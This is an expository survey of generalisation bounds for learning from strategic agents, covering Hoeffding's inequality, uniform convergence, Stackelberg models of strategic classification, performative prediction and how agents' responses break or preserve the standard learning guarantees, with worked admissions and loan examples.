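# Generalisation bounds for learning from strategic agents whose data depend on the model

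## Empirical risk, Hoeffding's inequality and agents who respond to a model

A generalisation bound limits how far a model's average error on a sample can be from its expected error on new data from the same source. The simplest bounds in statistical learning theory rest on Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 inequality for averages of independent quantities. The textbook versions assume that the source of the data stays the same whichever model the learner picks. But when a model is used to decide who gets a loan, a job or a university place, people who know how it works have a reason to change what they submit. Strategic classification is the study of learning when people change their data in this way.

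### Loss, risk and empirical risk

Suppose a university uses a model to select students. Each applicant has features x, such as grades and test scores, and a label y, which records whether that applicant would succeed on the course. The model ω is the decision rule the learner chooses. A loss function ℓ(ω; x, y) measures the model's error on one applicant. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The squared loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual values.

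The risk of a model is its expected loss on a fresh applicant from the distribution D that generates applicants:

L(ω) = E[ℓ(ω; x, y)], with (x, y) drawn from D.

The learner does not know D and so cannot compute the risk. It has a sample of n applicants with their labels, and from these it can compute the empirical risk, the average loss on the sample:

L̂(ω) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(ω; xᵢ, yᵢ).

Empirical risk minimisation picks the model with the smallest L̂(ω) from a class fixed in advance. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, treat this rule as the basic learning method and ask for which classes it works, which depends on how closely L̂ approximates L.

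### Hoeffding's inequality for one fixed model

Suppose the losses X₁, …, Xₙ are independent, lie in [0,1] and share the mean μ. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that their average misses μ by ε or more:

P(|average − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

For a model fixed before the data arrive, Xᵢ is the loss on applicant i, the average is the empirical risk and μ is the risk. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, the exponent is −2 × 1,000 × 0.0025 = −5, and 2e⁻⁵ is about 0.013. So a university that tests one fixed model on 1,000 independent applicants and finds an error rate of 12% can put the true rate between 7% and 17%. The true rate is fixed but the interval depends on the sample, and an interval computed this way misses the true rate for at most about 1.3% of samples.

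*Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives the proof. The upper tail is the event that the deviations Xᵢ − μ add up to at least nε. Multiplying both sides of this inequality by a positive number λ and exponentiating leaves the event unchanged. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity reaches a level t > 0 with probability at most its mean divided by t) then bounds the probability by e^(−λnε) times the mean of the product of the n factors e^(λ(Xᵢ − μ)). Because the losses are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means. By Hoeffding's lemma, each of these means is at most e^(λ²/8), so the bound is exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). It is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The lower tail has the same bound, and adding the two gives the factor of 2.

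Independence is needed in only one line of that argument, but Seldin warns that without it the average may not converge at all. In an extreme case, all 1,000 losses are copies of one loss, so their average equals that loss, and increasing n does not bring it any closer to μ.

The exponential makes Hoeffding's bound much tighter in practice than Chebyshev's, which uses only the variance. For the case above, Chebyshev's inequality gives 0.1 and Hoeffding's gives 0.013. At n = 4,000, they give 0.025 and about four in a billion, respectively.

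If δ is the acceptable chance of failure, solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). An accuracy of 0.05 with δ = 0.05 requires 738 examples. Cutting δ to 0.005 raises that only to 1,199, whereas halving ε multiplies the number by four. If losses lie in [a, b], the exponent becomes −2nε²/(b − a)², so losses between 0 and 10 require a hundred times as many examples as losses between 0 and 1 for the same ε and δ.

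### Choosing a model after seeing the data

A learner picks the model that did best on the sample, but Hoeffding's inequality only covers a model fixed before seeing the sample. Seldin compares the problem to picking an archer for a competition after each has taken one trial shot. Each poor archer has a small chance of a lucky shot, so with enough poor archers, at least one will probably get lucky.

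The effect is large even with 1,000 examples. A model that decides by coin toss has a risk of 0.5, and the chance that it errs on 450 or fewer of 1,000 applicants is a little under one in a thousand. If the learner chooses among 1,000 such models with independent errors, the chance that at least one errs on 450 or fewer is about 58%. The learner would then pick such a model and report an error rate of 45% or less, although the model's risk is still 0.5.

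Seldin gives a worse case, in which the learner predicts from a student's identity number whether the student's birthday falls on an odd or an even day. Suppose there are 2,000 students, the sample holds 1,000 and the hypothesis class contains every possible rule. Some rule then fits the sample perfectly, so its empirical risk is zero. At least half of the students are outside the sample, and the rule's predictions for them are no better than guesses, so its risk is at least 1/4.

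What the learner needs is uniform convergence: the empirical risk is close to the true risk for every model in the class at once. Whichever model it then picks, the guarantee already covers the choice. For a finite class the union bound delivers this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, however the events depend on one another. With M models, each of which has a chance of at most 2 exp(−2nε²) of a misleading empirical risk,

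P(some model's empirical risk misses its risk by ε or more) ≤ 2M exp(−2nε²).

All M models share one sample, so their errors may be closely related. The union bound holds even if they are, but the examples must still be independent of each other, because each of the M terms is bounded using Hoeffding's inequality.

At n = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, the bound for a class of 100 models is 1.35, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Reducing it to 0.013 takes about 1,920 examples. For a million models it takes about 3,760, because the required n grows with the logarithm of the number of models. The birthday class has 2²⁰⁰⁰ rules, and even the logarithm of that number is so large that, with 1,000 examples, the bound allows a gap of more than 0.8.

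Uniform convergence also justifies empirical risk minimisation. Let ω̂ be the model in the class with the smallest empirical risk and ω* the one with the smallest true risk, and suppose that every model's empirical risk is within ε of its true risk. The true risk of ω̂ is then at most its empirical risk plus ε. Its empirical risk is no larger than that of ω*, which is at most the true risk of ω* plus ε. So the true risk of ω̂ is at most 2ε above that of ω*. A guarantee that holds up to a small error with probability at least 1 − δ is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

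### Infinite classes

Most useful classes are infinite. A linear model, for example, scores an applicant by ⟨ω, x⟩, the weighted sum of d features, and its weights can be any real numbers. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David work around this by noting that a computer that stores each weight in 64 bits can represent at most 2^(64d) models, a finite number whose logarithm is proportional to d. This rough estimate is usable, but it depends on how the computer stores numbers.

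A cover removes that dependence. It is a finite set of models, the centres, chosen so that every model in the class lies within a small distance ρ of one of them. For weight vectors of norm at most r in d dimensions, a volume argument shows that (1 + 2r/ρ)^d centres are enough. Suppose also that moving ω by a distance ρ changes the loss on any example by at most sρ, for some constant s. Then the risk and the empirical risk each move by at most sρ between a model and its nearest centre, and the gap between them grows by at most 2sρ. Setting ρ = ε/(4s) keeps that growth to ε/2. The union bound over the centres has to take care of the other ε/2, and it does so once

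n ≥ (2/ε²) × [ln(2/δ) + d ln(1 + 8rs/ε)].

With ten features, r = s = 1 and ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to about 43,600 examples, compared with 738 for a single fixed model. The constants are loose, and a finer argument would lower the figure. But the method needs the condition on s. If a tiny change in ω could change the losses abruptly, accurate risk estimates at the centres would not guarantee accurate estimates for the models between them.

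The 0–1 loss does jump in this way, because a decision flips when a score crosses the threshold. For such losses, the usual tool is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points to which a class's models can give every combination of yes and no. For example, cut-offs on a single test score have VC dimension 1, because no cut-off can admit the lower of two scores and reject the higher. Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, state the standard result that empirical risk minimisation needs a number of examples proportional to (VC dimension + log(1/δ))/ε², and that no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

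### The Stackelberg model of strategic classification

So far we have assumed that an applicant's features don't depend on the model. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with an admissions example in which they do. The number of books in a household correlates with a child's success at school, so a university might want to use it in admissions. Once parents know that it counts, they can fill an attic with unread books without changing the child's prospects.

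Their model is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. The learner moves first and publishes ω. An agent with true features x (its features before any response) then chooses reported features x′, which are the model's only input. Changing x into x′ has a cost c(x, x′) to the agent, and the learner knows the function c. Acceptance is worth +1 to the agent and rejection −1, so the agent chooses the x′ that maximises this value minus the cost. If the model would accept x, the agent reports x. If the model would reject x, the agent reports the lowest-cost x′ that the model would accept, provided that the cost is less than 2, the difference between the two outcomes. Otherwise it reports x. The response map is the rule that takes true features and a model to reported features.

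The learner wants its decisions on agents' reported features to match the labels that go with their true features. It therefore tries to minimise the strategic risk, which is the expected loss of a model on agents who respond to that same model. If an agent with true features x and label y reports b(x, ω) in response to model ω, the strategic risk is E[ℓ(ω; b(x, ω), y)].

Suppose a university wants applicants whose true test score exceeds 70, and coaching raises a score, but not ability, at a cost of 0.1 per point. Applicants will pay for any increase of less than 20 points. If the university sets its cutoff at 70, everyone with a true score above 50 gets in. With true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the rule makes no errors on true scores, but its strategic risk is 0.2. Strategic response can therefore invalidate the argument from sample to risk, as Zhang and Conitzer also show with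 a different example. A university that anticipates the coaching can set the cutoff at 90 and admit exactly the applicants it wants, but a qualified applicant with a true score of 75 then has to spend 1.5 on coaching. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) reviews later work on this side effect, which found that a more accurate learner can impose a heavier social burden.

Brückner and Scheffer used a Stackelberg game for this problem in 2011, before Hardt and colleagues, with spam filtering in mind. They defined the equilibrium on the sample, whereas Hardt and colleagues defined it on the underlying distribution, which makes a generalisation bound necessary. Hardt and colleagues also proved that for general cost functions even an approximately optimal model is computationally hard to find. This difficulty is separate from the statistical one, since a learner may be able to estimate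 the strategic risk of every candidate model and still have no quick way to search through them. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), which deals with the wider problem of models that change the data they are applied to, still uses Hardt and colleagues' two-player game.

### Best response and Nash equilibrium

An agent's best response is the report that maximises its utility given the model and, if other agents' reports affect that utility, given those reports too. For one agent with a smooth utility, the best response has a simple formula. Suppose the agent's utility rises by g for each unit of the linear score ⟨ω, x′⟩ and falls by α times the squared distance between x and x′. Setting the derivative to zero gives x′ = x + gω/(2α), if that point is a permissible report. For ω = (0.6, 0.8), g = 1 and α = 2, an applicant at (0.5, 0.5) reports (0.65, 0.7), which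 raises the score by 0.25.

Applicants' responses to a model usually affect one another. In *Strategic ranking*, Liu, Garg and Borgs (2022) study admissions in which an applicant's reward depends on their rank after everyone has made an effort, so the right amount of effort depends on what the others do. In *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024) let k applicants respond to one published model and allow for externalities, where one agent's report affects another's utility. They expect the agents to settle into a pure Nash equilibrium, a set of reports from which no agent gains by changing its own report alone. The learner still moves first, but it now has to judge a model by the equilibrium that follows from it.

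An example with two applicants and the unread books is enough to check the definition. Acceptance is worth 1 to each family and rejection −1, and an applicant without the books is rejected. The books cost 1 if one family buys them and 1.5 each if both do. When both buy, each ends with 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and a family that backed out would drop to −1, so this is an equilibrium. It is the only one, because a family without books always gains by buying them. If the price when both buy is instead 2.5, each would end with −1.5 and would rather back out. There are then two equilibria, each with exactly one family buying, and the definition does not determine which one occurs.

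## Which premise of the Hoeffding argument fails

The argument that takes a learner from empirical risk to true risk has five premises:

- Independence: the units whose losses the learner averages are independent of one another.
- Matching distribution: those units come from the same distribution as the ones the model will face in use.
- Fixed loss: for each model, the learner could write down the function that turns a unit into a loss before seeing the sample.
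- Bounded loss: every loss lies in a known interval.
- Finite approximation: finitely many models, or finitely many patterns of decisions on a sample, can stand in for the whole class.

A learner that tests a single model needs only the first four premises. It also needs finite approximation if it picks a model after seeing the data. Which premise fails depends more on what the learner recorded and what it knows about the agents' response than on how cleverly they respond.

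### A loss that includes the response

Hoeffding's inequality can still apply when reports depend on the model, for example if the learner has recorded true features and knows the response map. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set up a general framework for models that change the data they are tested on. They wrote that this dependence "defeats traditional theory for risk minimization", but they were considering a learner who does not know how the data will change.

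Fix a model ω. An agent with true features x and label y reports b(x, ω), so its loss is

h_ω(x, y) = ℓ(ω; b(x, ω), y).

The model ω appears in both the decision and the response, but it is constant in both places, so h_ω is a function of x and y alone. If the agents' true features and labels are independent draws from D, then the n values of h_ω are also independent, and each has expectation equal to the strategic risk of ω. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to ω just as it would to a model that nobody responds to.

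Zhang and Conitzer build their method on this fact. They replace each sampled agent's true features with the most favourable features the agent could report, and the resulting average loss is an unbiased estimate of the strategic risk. They explicitly assume that the people in the training data had no interest in manipulating the learner and so did not change their features.

A learner with true features can still go wrong by leaving the response out of the loss, as the university did when it set its cutoff at 70 and ignored coaching. A larger sample does not correct this mistake. Zhang and Conitzer give an example with only eight possible classifiers, so a modest sample is enough to estimate the plain risk of all eight very well. Yet a classifier with no errors on the sample has a strategic risk of at least 0.5, while another classifier has a strategic risk of zero. The learner could find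 the better one by computing the strategic loss on the same sample.

Choosing ω after seeing the data causes no more difficulty than it does when agents don't respond. The union bound has to cover the composed losses h_ω instead of the plain losses, but a finite class of M models has at most M composed losses, so the bound is still 2M exp(−2nε²). With 10,000 agents and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.014 for one model and 0.020 for a hundred, whether or not agents respond. This argument doesn't cover infinite classes, which are discussed below.

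### Records that answer another model

Now suppose the learner has reports instead of true features. True scores x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is positive when x is at least 0.5. Agents can raise their reported score by up to 0.2 without changing their correct label, and do so only if this gets them to the threshold. The learner has been using a threshold of 0.5 and has recorded agents' reports under it, along with their correct labels.

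Everyone with a true score between 0.3 and 0.5 reported exactly 0.50. In the records, a fifth of the agents therefore have a score of 0.50 and a negative label, and everyone above 0.50 has a positive label. On these records, a threshold of 0.51 correctly rejects the whole cluster at 0.50 and errs only on the 1% of agents between 0.50 and 0.51. But after the learner deploys it, agents with true scores from 0.31 upwards reach 0.51, and the 19% between 0.31 and 0.50 are wrongly accepted. A threshold of 0.70 does badly on the records because it rejects everyone between 0.50 and 0.70. After deployment, those agents all raise their scores to 0.70, nobody with a true score below 0.5 can reach 0.70, and there are no errors.

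| Threshold | Error on reports recorded under 0.50 | Error once deployed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |

For thresholds from 0.51 to 0.70, the two errors add up to 0.20, so the threshold that looks best in this range is the worst one to deploy. A larger sample does not help. With 10,000 agents, the 95% Hoeffding margin is 0.014, and a learner testing 0.51 would conclude that the threshold's error is no more than about 0.024. With a million agents, the margin is 0.0014, and the learner would put the error between 0.009 and 0.011, although the error after deployment would be about 0.19.

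Hoeffding's inequality gives a correct guarantee here, because the threshold 0.51 does have an expected error of 0.01 on the distribution that produced the records. Perdomo and colleagues call this quantity the decoupled performative risk: the expected loss of one model on data that another model induces. It equals the strategic risk when the two models are the same, which is why the values in the first row of the table agree. In general, the records are a fair test only of the threshold to which the agents were responding. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) note in their survey of the field, *Performative Prediction*, the available data generally carry no information about how any other model would perform after deployment. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) attributes this obstacle to the fact that a learner can compute statistics only from samples collected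 under models it has already deployed.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also split a model's deployed risk into its risk on the current data and the change in risk that deployment causes. For the threshold 0.51, the deployed risk is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, and for 0.70 it is 0.20 − 0.20 = 0. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error in the first term only.

If the learner had recorded true scores, the same 10,000 agents would have been enough. For any threshold t, it could compute the fraction of agents who are either below 0.5 with a true score of at least t − 0.2 or above 0.5 with a true score below t − 0.2. For t = 0.51, this gives 0.19 to within 0.014. Knowing the response map alone is not enough. To evaluate a threshold of 0.60, the learner needs to know how many agents in the cluster at 0.50 had true scores above 0.40, and it cannot tell because they all made the same report.

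### Bounding the change in distribution

One possible repair is to accept that the two distributions differ and to bound the difference. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, adapt a classical result on transferring a model from one population to another. They show that the error of a model on the distribution it induces is at most the sum of three terms:

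- its error on the source data;
- the smallest total error that any single model in the class achieves over the two distributions;
- the largest difference between the two distributions in how often two models of the class disagree.

The threshold example shows that such a bound can be correct and still lead a learner to choose the wrong threshold. Suppose the source distribution is the reports recorded under the threshold 0.50, and the induced distribution is the reports under the threshold 0.51. The first term is 0.01. A threshold just above 0.51 errs on about 1% of each distribution, so the second term is about 0.02. Two thresholds disagree on the agents who report between them, and the interval from 0.50 up to, but not including, 0.51 holds 21% of the recorded reports and none of the induced ones, so the third term is 0.21. The total is about 0.24, which is above the deployed error of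 0.19. For the threshold 0.70, the same calculation gives 0.20 + 0 + 0.40 = 0.60, although the deployed error is zero. The bound holds for both thresholds, but it is lower for the one with the higher deployed error. The learner would also have trouble computing the bound because, as Chen and colleagues point out, practitioners cannot observe the induced distribution until they deploy the model.

A limit on how fast the distribution can move avoids that problem. Perdomo and colleagues measure movement by the earth mover's distance, the average distance data points have to travel to turn one distribution into the other. They call the response sensitive to degree s if this distance is at most s times the distance between the models that produced the two distributions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that the deployed risk is then at most the risk on the recorded data plus L × s × (distance between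 the models), where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.

In the threshold example, s is 0.4, and raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 moves reports by an average of 0.0039. If the loss had L = 1, the risk could therefore rise by at most 0.004. But the error of the 0.51 threshold rises by 0.18, because the 0–1 loss has no finite L. The 19% of agents who move from 0.50 to 0.51 change their reports by only 0.01, but this takes them from rejection to acceptance. A small shift in the data therefore guarantees a small shift in risk only if the loss changes gradually, and the loss a university cares about usually does not.

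Reweighting is a third option. If a certain kind of report is twice as common under the new model as under the old one, the learner can count each such record twice. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, prove a generalisation bound for this method when the learner knows the ratios, no ratio exceeds a constant M, and each ratio depends on the model only through its decision on that data point. The bound grows in proportion to M. Agents who stop as soon as they reach a threshold violate these conditions. Under a threshold of 0.51, a fifth of all agents report exactly 0.51, but under a threshold of 0.50 that exact report has probability zero, so no finite weights can make data collected under 0.50 match the distribution under 0.51.

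### Responses that change the label

Many responses also change the outcome the learner wants to predict. Chen and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant with $40,000 of debt and $20,000 of savings, who sees that the model penalises debt more than it rewards savings and uses all the savings to pay off half the debt. This may well affect whether the applicant can repay a new loan. If so, the label changes along with the features, and a learner that keeps the old labels has the wrong distribution even if it predicts the new features perfectly.

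The learner can build a known effect on labels into the loss, just as with a known effect on features. Kirev and colleagues consider a medical model that makes a disease more likely to progress by predicting that it will. If a patient's disease would otherwise have progressed with probability p, this prediction raises the probability to (1 − a)p + a, where a is known. The prediction is then wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − p) instead of 1 − p. To estimate the deployed error from the original data, the learner therefore counts each false alarm as 1 − a errors and each missed case as one. This loss is again a fixed, bounded function of independent data, so Hoeffding's inequality applies.

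If the learner knows the effect only roughly, some error remains however much data it collects. Kirev and colleagues describe the effect with four parameters and assume that the learner knows only an interval containing each one, with the interval lengths adding up to w. For any learning method and any sample size, there is then a case in which, with probability at least one half, the deployed error exceeds the best achievable by w/4 or more. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) has a bound with a similar form. Its learner first estimates, from separate data, how features determine outcomes. Two terms of the bound shrink in proportion to 1/√n, but a third is proportional to the error of that earlier estimate, so a larger training sample does not reduce it.

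### Agents and rounds that are not independent

When each agent responds alone, its report depends only on its own features and on ω, so reports are as independent as the features. In the game that Hossain and colleagues study, an agent's equilibrium report depends on the features of everyone in its population. The losses of two agents in one population can then be dependent even if their true features are independent, because both losses are functions of the same k sets of features. Hossain and colleagues therefore apply Hoeffding's inequality to the average loss of each population rather than to individual agents' losses.

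Dependence between agents causes a different error from the one in the threshold example. If all populations have the same size, the average loss over a sample of populations still has the right expectation when its agents are dependent, so the learner's interval is centred correctly but is too narrow. Sampling more populations corrects this. When the records show agents' responses to a different model, the interval has the right width for the number of agents but is centred in the wrong place, and collecting more of the same data does not correct it.

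A learner who retrains on responses to its earlier models can have both problems. It chooses the second model using first-round data, and agents in the second round respond to that model, so their reports depend on who was in the first sample. The pooled rounds are therefore not an independent sample from any single distribution. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which agents arrive one by one and every update relies on data already distorted by responses to past classifiers. The second round alone is still a valid test of the second model, since the learner fixed that model before the new agents arrived.

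### Losses without a limit

The 0–1 loss lies between 0 and 1 whatever agents report, but losses that grow with the score can become large when agents manipulate their features. Under the quadratic cost introduced earlier, an agent raises its score by g‖ω‖²/(2α). If the cost coefficient α in the earlier example were 0.05 instead of 2, the applicant would raise the score by 10 instead of 0.25, and a squared loss could reach 100 or more. If α can be arbitrarily close to 0 for some agents, no finite interval contains all the losses and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. Hossain and colleagues rule this out by restricting every reported feature to between 0 and 1, which keeps the score between −r√d and r√d.

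As long as some limit exists, its effect on the bound is often small. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) gives a bound for a strategic version of the hinge loss, a substitute for the 0–1 loss that grows in proportion to how far a score falls on the wrong side. If true features have norm at most X, weight vectors have norm at most B and agents can move a distance of at most u, the strategic error exceeds the average hinge loss on the sample by no more than

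[B(4X + u) + 3√ln(1/δ)] / √n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. For B = X = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.092 if agents cannot move and 0.094 if they can move by 0.2. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, obtain a bound for a related loss that has the same form as the ordinary one, with two of its constants doubled.

### Classes that become too rich

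The remaining premise is finite approximation, which an agent's response can break even when the learner has true features and knows the response map. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) gives a construction in which agents on a line can each move by up to 1/3. With three agents, at 1.333, 2.333 and 3.333, the class has one model for each subset of {1, 2, 3}, and each model accepts only a few isolated points. The model for {1, 3} accepts only 1.101 and 3.101, where the digits 101 after the decimal point indicate that 1 and 3 are in the subset and 2 is not. The agents at 1.333 and 3.333 can reach an accepted point, but the agent at 2.333 cannot.

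Each accepted point carries the code of its own subset, so no two models accept the same point. The class therefore has VC dimension 1 if agents don't respond. When agents do move, the eight models produce all eight combinations of decisions on the three agents, so the VC dimension is at least 3. The same construction works for any number of agents. Filmus and colleagues extend it to a single class that has VC dimension 1 before agents respond and infinite VC dimension afterwards, however small the distance agents can move. With infinite VC dimension, no sample size guarantees a good choice of model for every distribution.

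Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each of these models separately, but the step from each model to all of them at once fails because the composed losses are far more varied than the original ones. Learnability returns if both the models and the permitted moves can be defined using only arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms, as linear classifiers and the usual distance-based costs can. Such results are naturally stated in terms of the effective classifier, which is the rule that maps true features to decisions once agents have responded.

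Covering arguments can fail for a related reason. They need losses that change gradually with the model, but agents' responses can jump. In the threshold example, an agent with a true score of 0.30 reports 0.50 when the threshold is 0.50 and stays at 0.30 when it is any higher. A tiny change in the model moves the report by 0.2, so even a smooth loss would jump. The class is still easy to learn, because a threshold of t acts as a threshold of t − 0.2 on true scores and the VC dimension stays at 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list such jumps among the weaknesses of the standard model of perfectly rational agents, since real responses often do not show them. Responses do not jump under the quadratic cost. With g = 1 and α = 2, an agent's report moves by at most 0.25 per unit change in ω.

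The table lists the failures with the kinds of assumption that repair them.

| Failure | Premise that breaks | Assumption that repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| The learner has true features but leaves the response out of the loss | Matching distribution | A known response map, built into the loss |
| The recorded reports answer another model | Matching distribution | True features and a known response map; or a limit on how fast reports move, with a loss that changes gradually; or known and bounded density ratios |
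| The response changes labels | Matching distribution | A known effect on outcomes, or a separate estimate of it whose error enters the bound |
| The learner treats agents in one population as independent | Independence | Independent populations, each counted as one unit |
| The learner pools data from several deployments | Independence and matching distribution | A fresh sample for each model, or a limit on how one round affects the next |
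| Cheap manipulation pushes scores without limit | Bounded loss | A bounded range of reports, or a minimum cost of manipulation |
| Responses make the class too rich, or jump as the model changes | Finite approximation | A finite VC dimension for the effective classifiers, or reports that move smoothly with the model |

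## Bounds when true features are recorded and the response is known

When a learner has true features and knows the response map, the sample size it needs depends on how varied the effective classifiers are. Suppose for now that each agent responds alone, wants to be accepted, and keeps the same label whatever it reports. Zhang and Conitzer point out that the exact costs then don't matter, because an agent considers any report that costs less than acceptance is worth and ignores the rest. A manipulation graph is enough to describe the response. It has an arrow x → x′ when an agent with true features x can report x′, including an arrow from each x to itself.

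### An example with three features

Zhang and Conitzer's example uses all eight possible classifiers on three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, which can be pictured as no certificate, a basic certificate and an advanced one. Applicants can fake the next certificate up, so x₁ → x₂ and x₂ → x₃, but they cannot skip a level. Half of the applicants have no certificate and are unqualified. The other half have the basic certificate and are qualified, so nobody has the advanced one.

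| Certificates the rule accepts | Error on true features | Strategic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Basic | 0 | 0.5 |
| Advanced | 0.5 | 0 |
| None, basic | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None, advanced | 1 | 0.5 |
| Basic, advanced | 0 | 0.5 |
| None, basic, advanced | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(In the first column, "Nothing" is the rule that rejects everyone, and "None" means that the rule accepts applicants without a certificate.)

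Once both kinds of applicant are in the sample, ordinary empirical risk minimisation picks a rule with zero training error, which accepts applicants with the basic certificate and rejects those without it. After deployment, unqualified applicants fake the basic certificate and are accepted, so the rule misclassifies half of all applicants. A rule that accepts only the advanced certificate would make no mistakes after deployment, because qualified applicants can fake that certificate and unqualified ones cannot. But on true features it rejects everyone in the sample, so it has the same training error as a rule that never accepts anybody.

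### Incentive-aware empirical risk

Write f(x) = 1 if the rule f accepts the report x, and f(x) = 0 if it rejects it. The effective classifier f̂ gives each agent the best decision it can get:

f̂(x) = max f(x′), over all x′ with x → x′.

Zhang and Conitzer define the incentive-aware empirical risk of f as

(1/n) Σ |f̂(xᵢ) − yᵢ|.

This is the unbiased estimate described earlier. Each term is the strategic loss of f on one agent, so if f is fixed, the term's expected value is the strategic risk and Hoeffding's inequality applies.

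With three features, very little data is enough to identify a single best rule. If the sample contains both kinds of applicant, only the rule that accepts just the advanced certificate has an incentive-aware empirical risk of zero. In a sample of ten applicants, the chance that one kind is missing is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%.

For larger classes the learner needs uniform convergence, which follows from the ordinary theory. The strategic loss of f on an agent is the ordinary loss of f̂ on that agent's true features, so the strategic risk of f equals the ordinary risk of f̂. Minimising the incentive-aware empirical risk over a class H is therefore the same calculation as ordinary empirical risk minimisation over the effective class Ĥ, which contains f̂ for every f in H. The standard theorem then gives a sample size of order

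(VC(Ĥ) + log(1/δ)) / ε².

With that many agents, the chosen rule's strategic risk is within ε of the lowest in H with probability at least 1 − δ. As in ordinary learning, this sample size is optimal up to a constant factor.

The learner still has to deploy f, not f̂. In the certificate example, the effective classifier of "advanced only" accepts both the basic and advanced certificates. If the learner published that rule, unqualified applicants would fake the basic certificate.

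*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* extends this approach to agents who want different things. Each agent has a preference r, the value it places on acceptance over rejection, which can be negative. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, some people with paid leave wanted to be tested, while some without it avoided tests for fear of losing income. Adversarial attacks, in which every agent wants the wrong decision, are a special case. The strategic VC dimension is the largest number of agents, each with its own features and preference, for whom the class can produce every combination of decisions after they respond. It replaces VC(Ĥ) in the sample size. The learner must know r for the agents in its sample but not for later agents.

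### Response can shrink or enlarge the class

The effective class can be much simpler than the original. Zhang and Conitzer describe a financial institution that selects customers by the savings balance on a bank statement. Customers can report less than they have by moving money to another account before the statement date, but they cannot report more. The class of all possible sets of acceptable balances has infinite VC dimension. A customer qualifies if some acceptable balance is no higher than their own, so every rule works as a threshold at the lowest balance it accepts, and the effective class has VC dimension 1.

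When true features are recorded and the response is known, the strategic risk is easy to estimate, but it can still be high. Suppose an institution wants to accept only customers with low savings, who make up half of all customers. Anyone with more money can appear to have less, so no rule has a strategic risk below 0.5.

Strategic reporting can also raise the VC dimension. For example, the class of rules that each accept exactly one whole number has VC dimension 1, since no rule accepts two different numbers. Suppose agent 0 can report 3 or 5, and agent 1 can report 4 or 5. The rule that accepts only 5 then accepts both agents, 4 accepts only agent 1, 3 accepts only agent 0, and 2 accepts neither. These are all four combinations, so the effective class has VC dimension at least 2. Zhang and Conitzer's general version has m agents and 2ᵐ reports, one for each subset of the agents, and an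 agent can make the reports whose subsets include it. The effective dimension is then m. Filmus and colleagues use a similar encoding in their construction with agents on a line.

### Agents with a limited number of reports

In that construction, each agent needs 2ᵐ⁻¹ reports besides its own features, which is 512 for ten agents and more than 500,000 for twenty. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) proves that the VC dimension can grow in this way only when agents have so many reports to choose from. Let Δ be the largest out-degree of the manipulation graph, so that each agent has at most Δ reports besides its true features, and let V be the VC dimension of the original class. The effective class then has a VC dimension of order at most V log(ΔV).

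The proof counts decisions. What happens to an agent under a rule depends only on the rule's decisions at the agent's own features and at the Δ or fewer others it can report. For m agents, that is at most m(Δ + 1) points. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension V can produce at most (eN/V)^V patterns of decisions on N points, if N is at least V. To produce all 2ᵐ combinations of outcomes for the m agents, the class needs at least 2ᵐ patterns, so

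2ᵐ ≤ (e·m(Δ + 1)/V)^V.

The left side grows exponentially in m and the right side only polynomially, so m cannot be very large. For V = 10 and Δ = 100, the inequality fails once m exceeds 116. Raising Δ to 10,000 increases this limit only to 189.

A learner therefore needs a sample of order at most (V log(ΔV) + log(1/δ))/ε². For any V and Δ, Cohen and colleagues also build a class with effective dimension at least V log₂ Δ, so the log Δ factor is sometimes unavoidable. If some rule in the class has zero strategic risk, the ε² in these sample sizes improves to ε, up to a factor of log(1/ε).

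To compute the incentive-aware empirical risk, the learner only has to know which reports each sampled agent could have made, not the whole graph. Cohen and colleagues note that the learner can obtain true features by accepting everyone while it collects data, since nobody then has a reason to misreport. It therefore does not need to observe true features before it deploys anything.

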